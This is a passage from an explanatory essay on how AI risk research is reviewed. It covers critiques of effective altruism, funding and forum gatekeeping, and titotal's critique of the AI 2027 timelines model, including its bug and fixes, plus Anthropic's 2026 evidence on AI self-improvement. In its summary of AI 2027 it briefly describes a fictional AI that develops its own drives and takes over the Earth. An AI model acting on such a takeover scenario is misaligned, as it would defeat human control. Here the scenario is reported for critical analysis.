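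Cremer's claim that the standards were unequal is plausible, given the experiment in which reviewers checked positive results less carefully, but nobody tested her and Kemp's reviewers on a matching paper that defended the field. Cremer and Kemp had also invited some of the extra scrutiny by seeking out sceptics, and a paper that attacks a whole field usually draws more objections than one that adds to it. Cremer thought the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism, but with about twenty reviewers she could not easily have separated the effect of loyalty from that of knowing the ideas under attack. If she and Kemp had published the reviews, with names removed where necessary, outsiders could have judged how many of the objections were fair.

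### The replies

Some people who read drafts told Cremer and Kemp that the community already held a wide range of views and welcomed criticism, and that the techno-utopian approach either did not exist or did not dominate the field. Cremer says the same people then tried to prevent publication. If they did, they undermined their claim about the community's openness, though they could still have been right about the techno-utopian approach. Cremer and Kemp describe that approach as an "ideal type" whose followers need not accept every part of it, which makes it hard to say who follows it or to show that it dominates.

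The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, responded publicly soon after the paper appeared. Cremer and Kemp had included his forthcoming book among the texts shaped by the approach. He did not dispute their account and said it pained him that people had discouraged them from publishing and made them worry about funding. He offered to pay for detailed criticism of the movement's ideas or to help critics in other ways. Other readers praised his reply.

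Defenders can fairly cite this as evidence that the community rewards criticism. Its forums have also carried detailed attacks on work its members admire, including Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute and criticism of *AI 2027*. But MacAskill made his offer after publication, and the pressure Cremer described came before it, so a junior researcher deciding whether to circulate a draft could not have counted on such an offer. The offer also let people inside the movement choose which critics to pay.

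Cremer reported that many members had privately thanked her for saying things they would not dare to say, and that some who agreed with the paper did not want to be named. When people are afraid to object, a lack of objections is weaker evidence that an idea has survived review. Suppose twenty researchers have each noticed a serious flaw in a popular idea. If each has a 30% chance of saying so in public, the chance that all of them stay silent is less than one in a thousand. If fear of losing funding cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 36%.

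*Democratising Risk* later became a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which appeared in September 2024. The chapter's opening is almost word for word the same as the preprint's, and the chapter still uses the authors' May 2021 count of 1,046 combined citations for two of Bostrom's papers.

### A study of the community

Cremer and Kemp wrote as insiders, whereas Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied the AI safety community from outside in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (published in the online journal *First Monday*, 2024). They asked how the community sustains itself socially, intellectually and through its organisations. For their ethnography, a close description of a group's practices, they examined web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

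Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They illustrated this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and starts following online forums about the future of AI. Because of the forums, the student decides to work on AI risk at a technology company, and then reads safety research posted on the same forums. By the time this person is qualified to review a paper on AI risk, the ideas in it have already shaped their education and career.

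Money also helped the community grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, supported many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund closed after the exchange went bankrupt, but the community kept its influence because its members already worked in companies, universities and policy organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for a code of research practice, adds that Ahmed and colleagues noted a heavy reliance on trust and reputation and a risk that everyone would come to think alike.

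None of this shows that the community's claims are false. Universities also recruit students through books, train them, and later ask them to referee papers by their teachers' friends. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community and did not examine similar ones in depth, so they cannot show that this one is unusually closed. *First Monday* published their article in a special issue. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors thought that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limited what computer scientists could say in mainstream publications. Readers who worry about sympathetic reviewers on the safety forums should have the same worry about a critical article in that issue.

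Somebody posted the article's abstract and introduction on Less Wrong because it seemed likely to interest people there. The post received three comments. One reader found the text hard to follow and could not identify its main point, the poster explained that they had not written it, and the third comment was about formatting. The forum allowed the criticism, but nobody there answered it. A journal can at least require a referee to address an article's claims before deciding whether to publish it.

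### Funders and gatekeepers

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Donors from the same circle also fund many of the programmes that train new safety researchers. An author, their reviewers and the organisation that trained them may therefore all depend on one funder.

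The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. A funder that pays for an article about its own excessive influence is not suppressing all criticism, but a journalist who already has funding takes less of a risk than a young researcher whose next grant is undecided. A reader of Transformer pointed out that anyone without private money has to satisfy somebody, whether a company, a university or a donor. Researchers are still safer when they can turn to several funders who disagree with one another.

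Forums have gatekeepers too. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of Less Wrong, admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good work on Less Wrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to get in. This probably keeps the quality of discussion high, and Transformer praises both sites for quick, detailed exchanges that are rare in academic venues. But a stranger with a strong objection can submit it to a journal without earning the editor's trust.

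The AI researcher David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues. Their usual reasons were that the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. The first reason suggests that they did not much want criticism from strangers, though none of the three suggests that they were hiding weak work.

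Researchers who don't engage with mainstream venues can miss what outsiders already know. Transformer reports that, according to specialists in language processing, this is why newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often reinvent existing methods. The field tries to work out how the internal parts of a neural network produce its answers. Even many quick comments will not reveal the duplication if none of the commenters has read the older papers.

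Unequal standards can also favour optimistic claims about AI. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar inside the company than claims about its dangers. Another former employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. Cremer and Kemp, by contrast, met resistance when they criticised people who give warnings. In both cases, the stricter review fell on conclusions that could cause trouble for the organisation or its funders.

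### Where safety research appears

Safety researchers publish many papers in peer-reviewed venues. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out work on AI safety or on AI ethics, the study of present harms such as bias. They found 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 concerned only safety, 2,959 only ethics and 609 both. They count work on making systems robust when conditions change as safety research, so many of the 2,874 may have little to do with superintelligence.

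Roytburg and Miller then looked at who wrote papers with whom. In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors came from the same side, compared with about half if authors from two groups of these sizes had paired up at random. The two fields are therefore clearly separate, though perhaps less so than 83.1% suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 had used terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller seem to have left these mixed authors out or put each of them on one side, because the percentages for safety authors, ethics authors and everyone together fit a calculation with only two groups.

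They counted co-authors because they considered citations a noisier measure, so their results do not show who reads or cites whom. People who never write together may still referee each other's work, and conference organisers, not authors, choose the referees. The study also excluded preprints and forum posts, so it cannot show whether safety research that skips conferences, which Cremer's complaint mostly concerns, gets more or less outside criticism than research that goes through them.

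The code in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would require authors to share their research materials and disclose the results of adversarial testing, so that people outside the community could check their claims. This would help most with experiments. It would have helped *Democratising Risk* less, because the paper had no data to share and the reviewers who wanted to stop it had already read the whole argument.

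## AI 2027 and the demand for a journal submission

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen said on the podcast EconTalk that, after some twenty years of serious discussion of AI and human extinction, he could not find "a single model" of the danger. Researchers have many models of pandemics and climate change, he said, and anyone can examine the assumptions and test the models against data. He invited people who fear AI to join "the discourse of science" and stop writing very long online essays that pile up arguments. He also thought them too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of an uncertain risk, according to the programme's summary, which Cowen (2023) reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*.

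Cowen wanted both formal models and peer review, but a claim can have one without the other. Chalmers's article on the singularity appeared in a journal but contained no model that anyone could fit to data, and a forecaster can post a complete model online without peer review.

Richard Ngo, who then worked on OpenAI's governance team, had answered Cowen a month earlier in a comment reprinted on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution (2023). Ngo agreed that researchers had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk, though he could have added the Singularity Institute's work from 2012. He doubted, however, that a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to show it was credible that advanced AI might seek power against people's wishes, and he expected most people who accepted this to agree that it deserved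 investigation. But Cowen was worried about new state powers, which need more support than a research programme does.

Other people replied online that Cowen had overlooked several models, including Tom Davidson's model of how fast AI might take off, Robin Hanson's older models of automation, and Carlsmith's six premises. Someone objected that the economic models end with machines running the economy and leave out the step in which they kill people. Another reader thought it unreasonable to demand equations for that step. Nobody has an equation for the chance of a war over Taiwan, so governments hold war games and ask experts. Even the COVID models combined equations for infection with guesses about how the public would behave. A third reader suspected that none of this would satisfy an economist, who would want to see the incentives of AI companies, regulators, thieves and the AIs themselves.

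One of the models on the list, Bio Anchors, shows how much can depend on a single number. Ajeya Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy in 2020. She used the human brain and other biological comparisons to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. Her central date was in the early 2050s. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander attributed that late date mainly to one parameter, the speed at which better algorithms reduce the computing power needed. Suppose, for illustration, that the target is 20 doublings away and that money and better chips supply one doubling a year. The wait is 15 years if algorithms add one doubling every three years, but 10 if they add one every year.

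A referee could not easily have corrected Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. According to Alexander, only one study of the subject existed when she wrote, and although she rounded its figure down, rounding it up would still have given a date far too late. But the referee could have asked for a wider range. One of Alexander's readers suspected that Cotra had arrived at a date that sounded respectable in 2020, since her later revisions moved it in the same direction as fashionable opinion. Alexander had considered this but came to believe it less, because Cotra had so little choice about the number.

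### The scenario and its reviewers

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released *AI 2027*, a story and a model, in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, led the group. Alexander wrote much of the story, which follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its series of AI agents. Agent-1 already helps greatly with AI research in late 2025, Agent-4 is better at it than any human by September 2027, and Agent-5 surpasses people in every field in 2028. In the darker of the two endings, AI has covered the Earth with data centres and laboratories by 2035, and the only humanlike creatures left are ones it has bred to approve of its work. Five supplements set out the research behind the story, and the group published the code for its simulations.

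The group said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, though some saw only parts of it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who received a draft, says in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that he read a little piece of it. Someone familiar with the drafts later commented that the group had sent him all of it, including the background research. Marcus could have received everything and read only a little, which is a weakness of this kind of review. Readers of *AI 2027* knew that many people had received it, but not whether any of them had run the code. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*.

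Marcus thought the scenario was effective fiction made to look like science. He found the supplement on timing thoughtful but noted that it supported much less than the story described. It argued that superhuman coding *could* arrive in 2027, and only one of its three forecasts gave even odds of that. The darker ending also requires machines to develop drives of their own, choose to attack people and succeed. Marcus also thought the story never explains how anybody gets from one agent to the next, and instead names techniques such as "neuralese recurrence" or moves to a meeting in the White House.

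Marcus also calculated that if the scenario needs eight independent things to happen, each with a 5% chance, the chance of all eight is about one in 26 billion. But he chose the 5% himself, and a 50% chance for each step would give one in 256. The steps are also not independent, since a machine that outperforms every AI researcher makes a still better machine more likely. Even if this exact scenario will almost certainly not happen, its ending could still be fairly likely, because other scenarios could end the same way.

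### A curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Titotal had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, so they read the supplement on timing and the code behind it. The supplement forecasts when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines a superhuman coder as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at such a company does, much faster and more cheaply.

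The simpler of the supplement's two methods uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. If an AI succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour, its 80% time horizon is one hour. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and estimated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic thought the horizon would need to reach a month and a half, while Eli Lifland thought it would need to reach ten years.

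The answer depends mostly on how fast the horizon doubles. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a curve the group called superexponential, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the last, the time for all of them together is

T + Tr + Tr² + Tr³ + … = T / (1 − r).

The group set T at 4.5 months and r at 0.9. The sum is then 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years. After that, the formula produces meaningless complex numbers. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so the curve reaches infinity on the same date however weak the AI is at the start.

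The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach Jurkovic's threshold, with a month counted as 167 working hours. It leaves out a further speed-up the model adds for AI's help with research.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 206 months | 45 months |

If the AI's starting point on the superexponential curve is changed from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, it arrives only about 15 months later. A Reddit user who made this change in the published code found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

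The authors later answered that nobody should change the starting horizon alone, because if doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI should also have a much slower first doubling. This answer works mathematically. Extending the same curve back to 15 nanoseconds gives a first doubling of about 16 years and a total of about 163 years for all the doublings. But T and r then have to describe AI as it was in 2025, so the forecast needed good evidence for both, and the original version treated r as if it were known exactly.

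The supplement gave several reasons for expecting doublings to get shorter. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. Titotal pointed out that this makes recent progress look faster than it was, so correcting for it would slow the trend. The authors withdrew the argument. Another reason was that METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, compared with seven months since 2019. METR based the faster figure on few data points and warned that it might reflect a one-time gain.

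The authors also thought that someone who can manage a one-month project needs few extra skills for a two-month one. Titotal doubted that this applies to language models, which learn from examples, because short tasks have far more examples and tutorials than long ones. Finally, the authors suggested that a superintelligence should be able to handle tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, though they did not fully endorse this argument in the original supplement.

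METR's data had only 11 points, too few to settle the matter. Titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each, and both matched the points closely. One reached infinity before 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. Titotal then drew six curves and endorsed none of them, though someone could defend each with a plausible story about which points to ignore. On these curves, the superhuman coder arrives in anywhere from less than a year to ten years, or never.

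### What the authors changed

Titotal also ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI research was progressing 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated the gain from AI tools over roughly this period at 3% to 30%.

The authors traced the mismatch to a bug. Their model assumed that AI multiplied the speed of research by about 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once superhuman coders existed. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain, which is the multiplier minus one. Halfway along, the gain would be the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, or about 0.87, making the multiplier 1.87. The code instead interpolated the multiplier itself, which made it 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Research in the middle of the simulation therefore ran more than 60% faster than intended.

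Other problems concerned what readers had been told. The authors had published a graph of the horizon that did not come from the model. It made each doubling 15% easier than the last, instead of 10%. Their preferred method, the more complicated of the two, was supposed to begin with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. Titotal found that the code never used this curve and instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland said the curve had informed those dates and agreed to make this clear. Titotal also made a mistake here, at first saying that the supplement left the dates out and calling this a falsehood. The dates were in one of its tables, and titotal corrected the post and apologised.

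The authors first replied in a comment under the critique, where they accepted some of these points and offered titotal $500. They said the critique was not strong enough to move their overall median significantly, but later added a note that it might be. About half a year after the critique, they reported the size of the change in a full reply. With Lifland's parameters, the simpler method had originally given a median date of August 2027 for the superhuman coder. The median moved to November 2029 after the authors addressed the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, who also received $500. Fixing the interpolation bug alone accounted for nine months of that shift. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

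In response to titotal's main objection, the AI Futures Project conceded that its reasons for the superexponential curve had been underdeveloped, but after more thought it decided that the curve had deserved a probability higher than 45%. It now largely accepted the argument from infinite horizons, though it allowed that even a superintelligence might have a finite one. METR measures a task by how long people need for it, so the group expected an AI that beats people at tasks of every length to have an infinite horizon. If AI reaches that point with finite computing power, the doublings must eventually get shorter.

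Even if the horizon does become infinite, the argument gives little evidence about when the doubling time starts to shorten. The horizon could double at a steady rate for years and speed up only near the end. The authors thought such a late change unlikely. Yet Lifland's own intuition was that the effect would become substantial for tasks lasting weeks or months, and he concluded that the formula, which the original forecast applied from 15 minutes onwards, was too aggressive for short horizons.

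In the discussion after the critique, somebody complained that the technical details looked like free parameters tuned to support the authors' intuitions. Lifland said he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent, and that the supplement lacked a prominent statement of how much it relied on judgement. He was reluctant to add a warning because he feared that readers outside his community would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative, though he admitted this might be motivated reasoning. A referee could have insisted on the warning, a power that critics on a forum did not have.

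### Whether a journal would have helped

Cowen thought titotal's post was excellent. In *Modeling errors in AI doom circles*, on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that he had been saying for years that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and that the episode vindicated him. He called the authors' first reply a "not very good non-response", which is harsh, since the reply admitted several mistakes. Cowen still takes AI itself seriously. He later signed a statement, discussed in a Cato Institute transcript, that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.

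The episode supports Cowen's view on formal modelling. Titotal could find the effects of an interpolation bug because AI 2027 came with an explicit model, specific numbers and published code. Nobody could have found such a bug if the forecast had been only a story.

His case for traditional peer review is weaker. Referees would probably have asked why each doubling should take 10% less time and why the model allowed no uncertainty about that figure, since both problems are visible in the text. They might well have missed the bug, because referees in experiments missed most planted errors. Few referees do as much work on a paper as Titotal did on his critique, which was almost as long as the document it criticised and included about a dozen original graphs.

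The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought Cowen's conclusion absurd. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote. The forecasters had posted their work, the physicist titotal had criticized it in detail, and they had fixed some of the problems and paid titotal for the critique. Mowshowitz agreed with several of the criticisms, including that the model broke down when it started from 15 nanoseconds and that it needed more uncertainty throughout. He thought they affected only the date of the superhuman coder. He also complained that titotal had used the word "bad" in the title and was holding a forecast to the standards of physics.

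Zvi noticed that titotal had looked at the model only because millions of people were watching a video about it, and concluded that authors who want peer review should "earn it with views". This is a poor rule for anyone who cares what those viewers believe, because the scrutiny comes after they have seen the claim.

A reader who replied to Zvi made this point at length. An independent editor would have sought the same kind of criticism before publication and then judged whether the authors' changes were enough. Instead, the authors decided for themselves which of titotal's points to accept. Most readers of *AI 2027* lacked the time or knowledge to check its methods and would never see the critique. They would see pages of serious-looking analysis and assume the authors knew what they were doing.

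Suppose a work contains ten errors. Referees who catch three before publication spare every reader those three. A critic who finds eight afterwards, but reaches only one reader in twenty, spares readers an average of 0.4 errors each. Later criticism would help more if the authors corrected the original before most people read it, but *AI 2027* reached many of its readers within weeks.

Referees can protect the first readers from errors only if the authors wait for review before publishing. A journal that took nine months would have delayed a forecast made in April 2025 until January 2026, when METR's data would have been badly out of date. The reader who replied to Zvi accepted that review can be frustratingly slow, but said that authors could get both review and public criticism by posting a preprint and submitting it to a journal at the same time. That would have given *AI 2027* a second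 set of critics and an editor to satisfy, but early visitors to the website would still have read the version with the bug.

In *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2025) argued for doing without journals. Dynomight wrote about how people had argued over the model and did not judge the model itself, which would have taken at least a couple of weeks. In dynomight's account of an ordinary journal paper, the authors write in obscure language, cite everyone who might referee it and hide its flaws. Unpaid, distracted referees look it over quickly. A reader who later spots something odd emails the authors and never hears back. Academics learn about errors in famous papers mostly through gossip, which outsiders don't hear.

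Dynomight then imagined a better process, in which Alice posts her ideas quickly, Bob asks her questions and posts a blunt but friendly critique, Alice accepts part of it and explains why she rejects the rest, and other people join in. Dynomight thought this was roughly what had happened with *AI 2027*. It is unfair to compare a journal at its worst with a forum at its best, but the forum example did describe a real event. Dynomight also acknowledged that the right system might vary by subject. Mathematicians can be strict about mistakes because checking a proof is easier than finding one.

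One of dynomight's readers answered that academic machine learning already works much like this, and that it works worse than the rest of computer science. Nearly all public criticism is of famous work. Nobody writes long posts about a paper that a theory conference barely accepted, but peer review forces a few experts to read it carefully. The objection doesn't apply to *AI 2027*, which was famous, but it applies to most other forecasts. A ministry could base a plan on an obscure model of AI progress that neither a referee nor a critic like titotal has examined. In that case a commissioned review would be well worth its cost.

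### Acting on a doubtful forecast

Titotal objected most strongly to people basing life decisions on the *AI 2027* model, as some had done. Titotal had no objection to rough models or science fiction, but thought a model should have strong theoretical support or match existing data before anyone relies on it, and that this one met neither condition. Titotal recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty and did not offer an alternative.

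The authors replied that people cannot avoid the question. Law school costs a lot up front and pays off over a career, so the decision to go depends on whether AI will soon do lawyers' work. A student who enrols while refusing to consider when that might happen is acting as if it were far off. Lifland thought an imperfect model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland also called their forecast the best available and challenged others to improve on it.

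Several people pointed out that being the best available model is not enough. One recalled an economics paper about government debt that politicians used to justify austerity in the 2010s. The paper became much less convincing after critics corrected a spreadsheet error. A model with false precision can do more harm than an honest guess because people give it more weight in an argument.

Another participant separated two claims that the dispute had mixed together. *AI 2027* was reasonable if it meant only that nobody should dismiss superhuman AI by 2027, but the evidence was far too weak if it meant that a large share of charitable spending, or of the world economy, should go into preparing for that year. The correction from 55% to 30% supports this distinction. By the expected-cost rule, a precaution against a superhuman coder in 2027 is worth taking at either figure if it costs a tenth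 of the loss it would prevent, but only at 55% if it costs half.

### How the forecast has fared

Soon after April 2025, Kokotajlo shifted his median from 2027 to 2028, and the group's next model, released in December 2025, gave later dates overall than the first. Some media reports misdescribed this change. In January 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead wrote in a clarification, summarised by Longterm Wiki, that they had never been confident that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2027. That is true of the forecasts in the supplement, though the title *AI 2027* made it easy to forget.

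The early part of the curve has held up well. It started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the same model a 50% horizon of an hour, four times as long. By May 2026 METR listed a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had evaluated in March. If the ratio between the two horizons was still four, the newer model had an 80% horizon of about four hours, which would be four doublings in 13 months. Four doublings would take 15.5 months on the superexponential curve and 18 months at a steady doubling time of 4.5 months. On this measure, both curves did better than Marcus, who had expected agents to remain at the stage of buggy demonstrations for years.

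This success is weak evidence on whether doublings get shorter, which was what titotal and the authors disagreed about. Over four doublings the two curves differ by only two and a half months, and the estimate of the newer model's horizon is too rough to tell them apart. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. That range doesn't show which curve is right either, because a steady rate would give 4.5 months and the superexponential curve would average about 3.9 over the first four doublings. The curves separate clearly at longer horizons, but METR warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

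A forecast can also be accurate for reasons unrelated to the quality of its method. After the authors fixed their bug, the superexponential curve matched the historical data much better than before. They admitted that this was luck, because they had not checked the model against past data before publishing it. Cotra used the only study available and explained her reasoning, but her date still seems to have been decades too late. Referees can judge whether authors tested a model, justified its parameters and described it honestly. They could have done this for *AI 2027* in April 2025, but they could not have known when a superhuman coder would arrive. If one arrives in December 2027, the median from the code with the interpolation bug will be four months off, while the corrected median will be almost two years off.

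## Claims of AI self-improvement in 2026

Titotal could find the bug in *AI 2027* because the forecasters had published their code. Much of the newest evidence for an intelligence explosion comes from inside AI companies, which publish the results but not the underlying records. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark presented the company's evidence in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on its website. They wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

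Fortune (2026) called the essay a "now-viral blog post", noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause. Favaro and Clark had asked only for the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing, and they expected that Anthropic would do so only if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Scientific American quoted their sentence about the option, so its readers could see that this differed from urging a pause.

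### What Anthropic measured

Some of the essay's evidence came from outside Anthropic, including METR's time-horizon measurements and public programming tests. Other researchers can repeat or criticise these. Anthropic's internal figures were new, and outsiders could not reproduce most of them.

By May 2026, Anthropic's AI system, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and tools, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and became eight times faster, the whole job would be only about 1.8 times faster, because the other half would take as long as before. Anthropic had already run into this problem, since people could not review code as quickly as Claude produced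 it.

In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's newest model as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded. A model rating the work of its own copy may miss the same mistakes the copy missed. If people had rated a sample of the sessions without seeing Claude's ratings, readers could have judged how far to trust those ratings.

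The test of research judgement shows why the details matter. Anthropic's staff picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. They showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A copy of Claude that knew how the session had ended compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

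Favaro and Clark acknowledged that this was not a like-for-like comparison, since they had chosen moments when the researcher could have done better. In a footnote, they reported a second test with 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. A model that wins 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second beats the researcher overall only if more than about two-thirds of all moments are of the first kind. The improvement from 51% to 64% is still evidence that the models are getting better. A referee would probably have asked them to move the 20% out of the footnote, because a reader who sees only the chart could easily think that Claude now has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

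Results are easier to interpret when someone sets the scoring rules in advance. In one experiment, Claude-powered agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

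Favaro and Clark thanked 17 people for feedback on their essay, including Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012 and later joined Anthropic. Colleagues can catch plenty of mistakes, and the essay's many caveats suggest that Favaro and Clark took care. But readers did not learn what the reviewers objected to, and no independent editor decided whether those objections had been answered.

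### Who leads the research

In September Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

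Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. The percentage also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. Suppose a project has one decision about what to study and nine routine experiments. If Claude runs the experiments and a person makes the decision, Claude leads 90% of the tasks, even if the decision matters more than all the experiments. Outsiders would need the records, or a fair sample of them, to judge whether 26% is reasonable. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of the tasks in AI research, which would help laboratories report their figures in the same terms.

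The figure changed slightly as others repeated it. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90%. These add up to more than 100%, but according to Mint, the larger figure includes the work that Claude leads.

Outsiders have reviewed some of Anthropic's claims in more depth. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. The reviewers pointed out how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys about AI's usefulness. They also thought the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR reviewed the report as it stood in April, then wrote a second review that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make,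 and explained the differences in an appendix. Journal readers rarely get such a full record. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not Mythos Preview, which produced the most striking results in the June essay.

### The September paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses what governments should do about such an explosion. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less, but leaves a precise definition to future work. The summary page from GovAI, an AI policy research group, is dated 28 September, and the preprint followed on 30 September.

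Neither version mentions a journal or referees. Chan and colleagues thank four named people and many GovAI staff for feedback, so the paper got informal review. Their evidence comes from refereed articles, preprints, and the companies' own reports, including Anthropic's index. The lack of a journal does not mean they could not get into one. Seven of the 22 also co-wrote an earlier warning about extreme risks from AI, which appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in *Science* in May 2024.

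The paper said that AI was "on track" to automate most AI research, and possibly all of it, within a few years. It said only that this *could* cause an intelligence explosion, on preliminary evidence and with much uncertainty. Its advice to governments was firmer, on the grounds that there might be no time to prepare once an explosion had begun. Firm advice is consistent with an uncertain forecast, since a precaution can be worth taking even if the event is unlikely.

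Some of this caution disappeared in the press. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* on the news site Axios, wrote that, according to the authors, AI that automates its own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. He added further down that they considered this far from certain. InfoCom's Greek report, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), noted that Pachocki and Clark had signed in a personal capacity, but it took the authors' doubts from Axios even though the paper was publicly available. Famous names bring a paper readers, but the willingness of 22 people to sign it doesn't show that anyone tried to find its mistakes.

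### A year of progress in five weeks

Olson also reported that a year's worth of advances could occur in a matter of weeks. The figure comes from a calculation in the paper's supplement, which a referee could check. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Chan and colleagues assume that

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, the problem that Thorstad stressed. If AI does all the research, better software provides more researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

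The paper uses averages from earlier work for λ (1.40) and β (1.01), which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of A then takes about 76% as long as the one before. The paper starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

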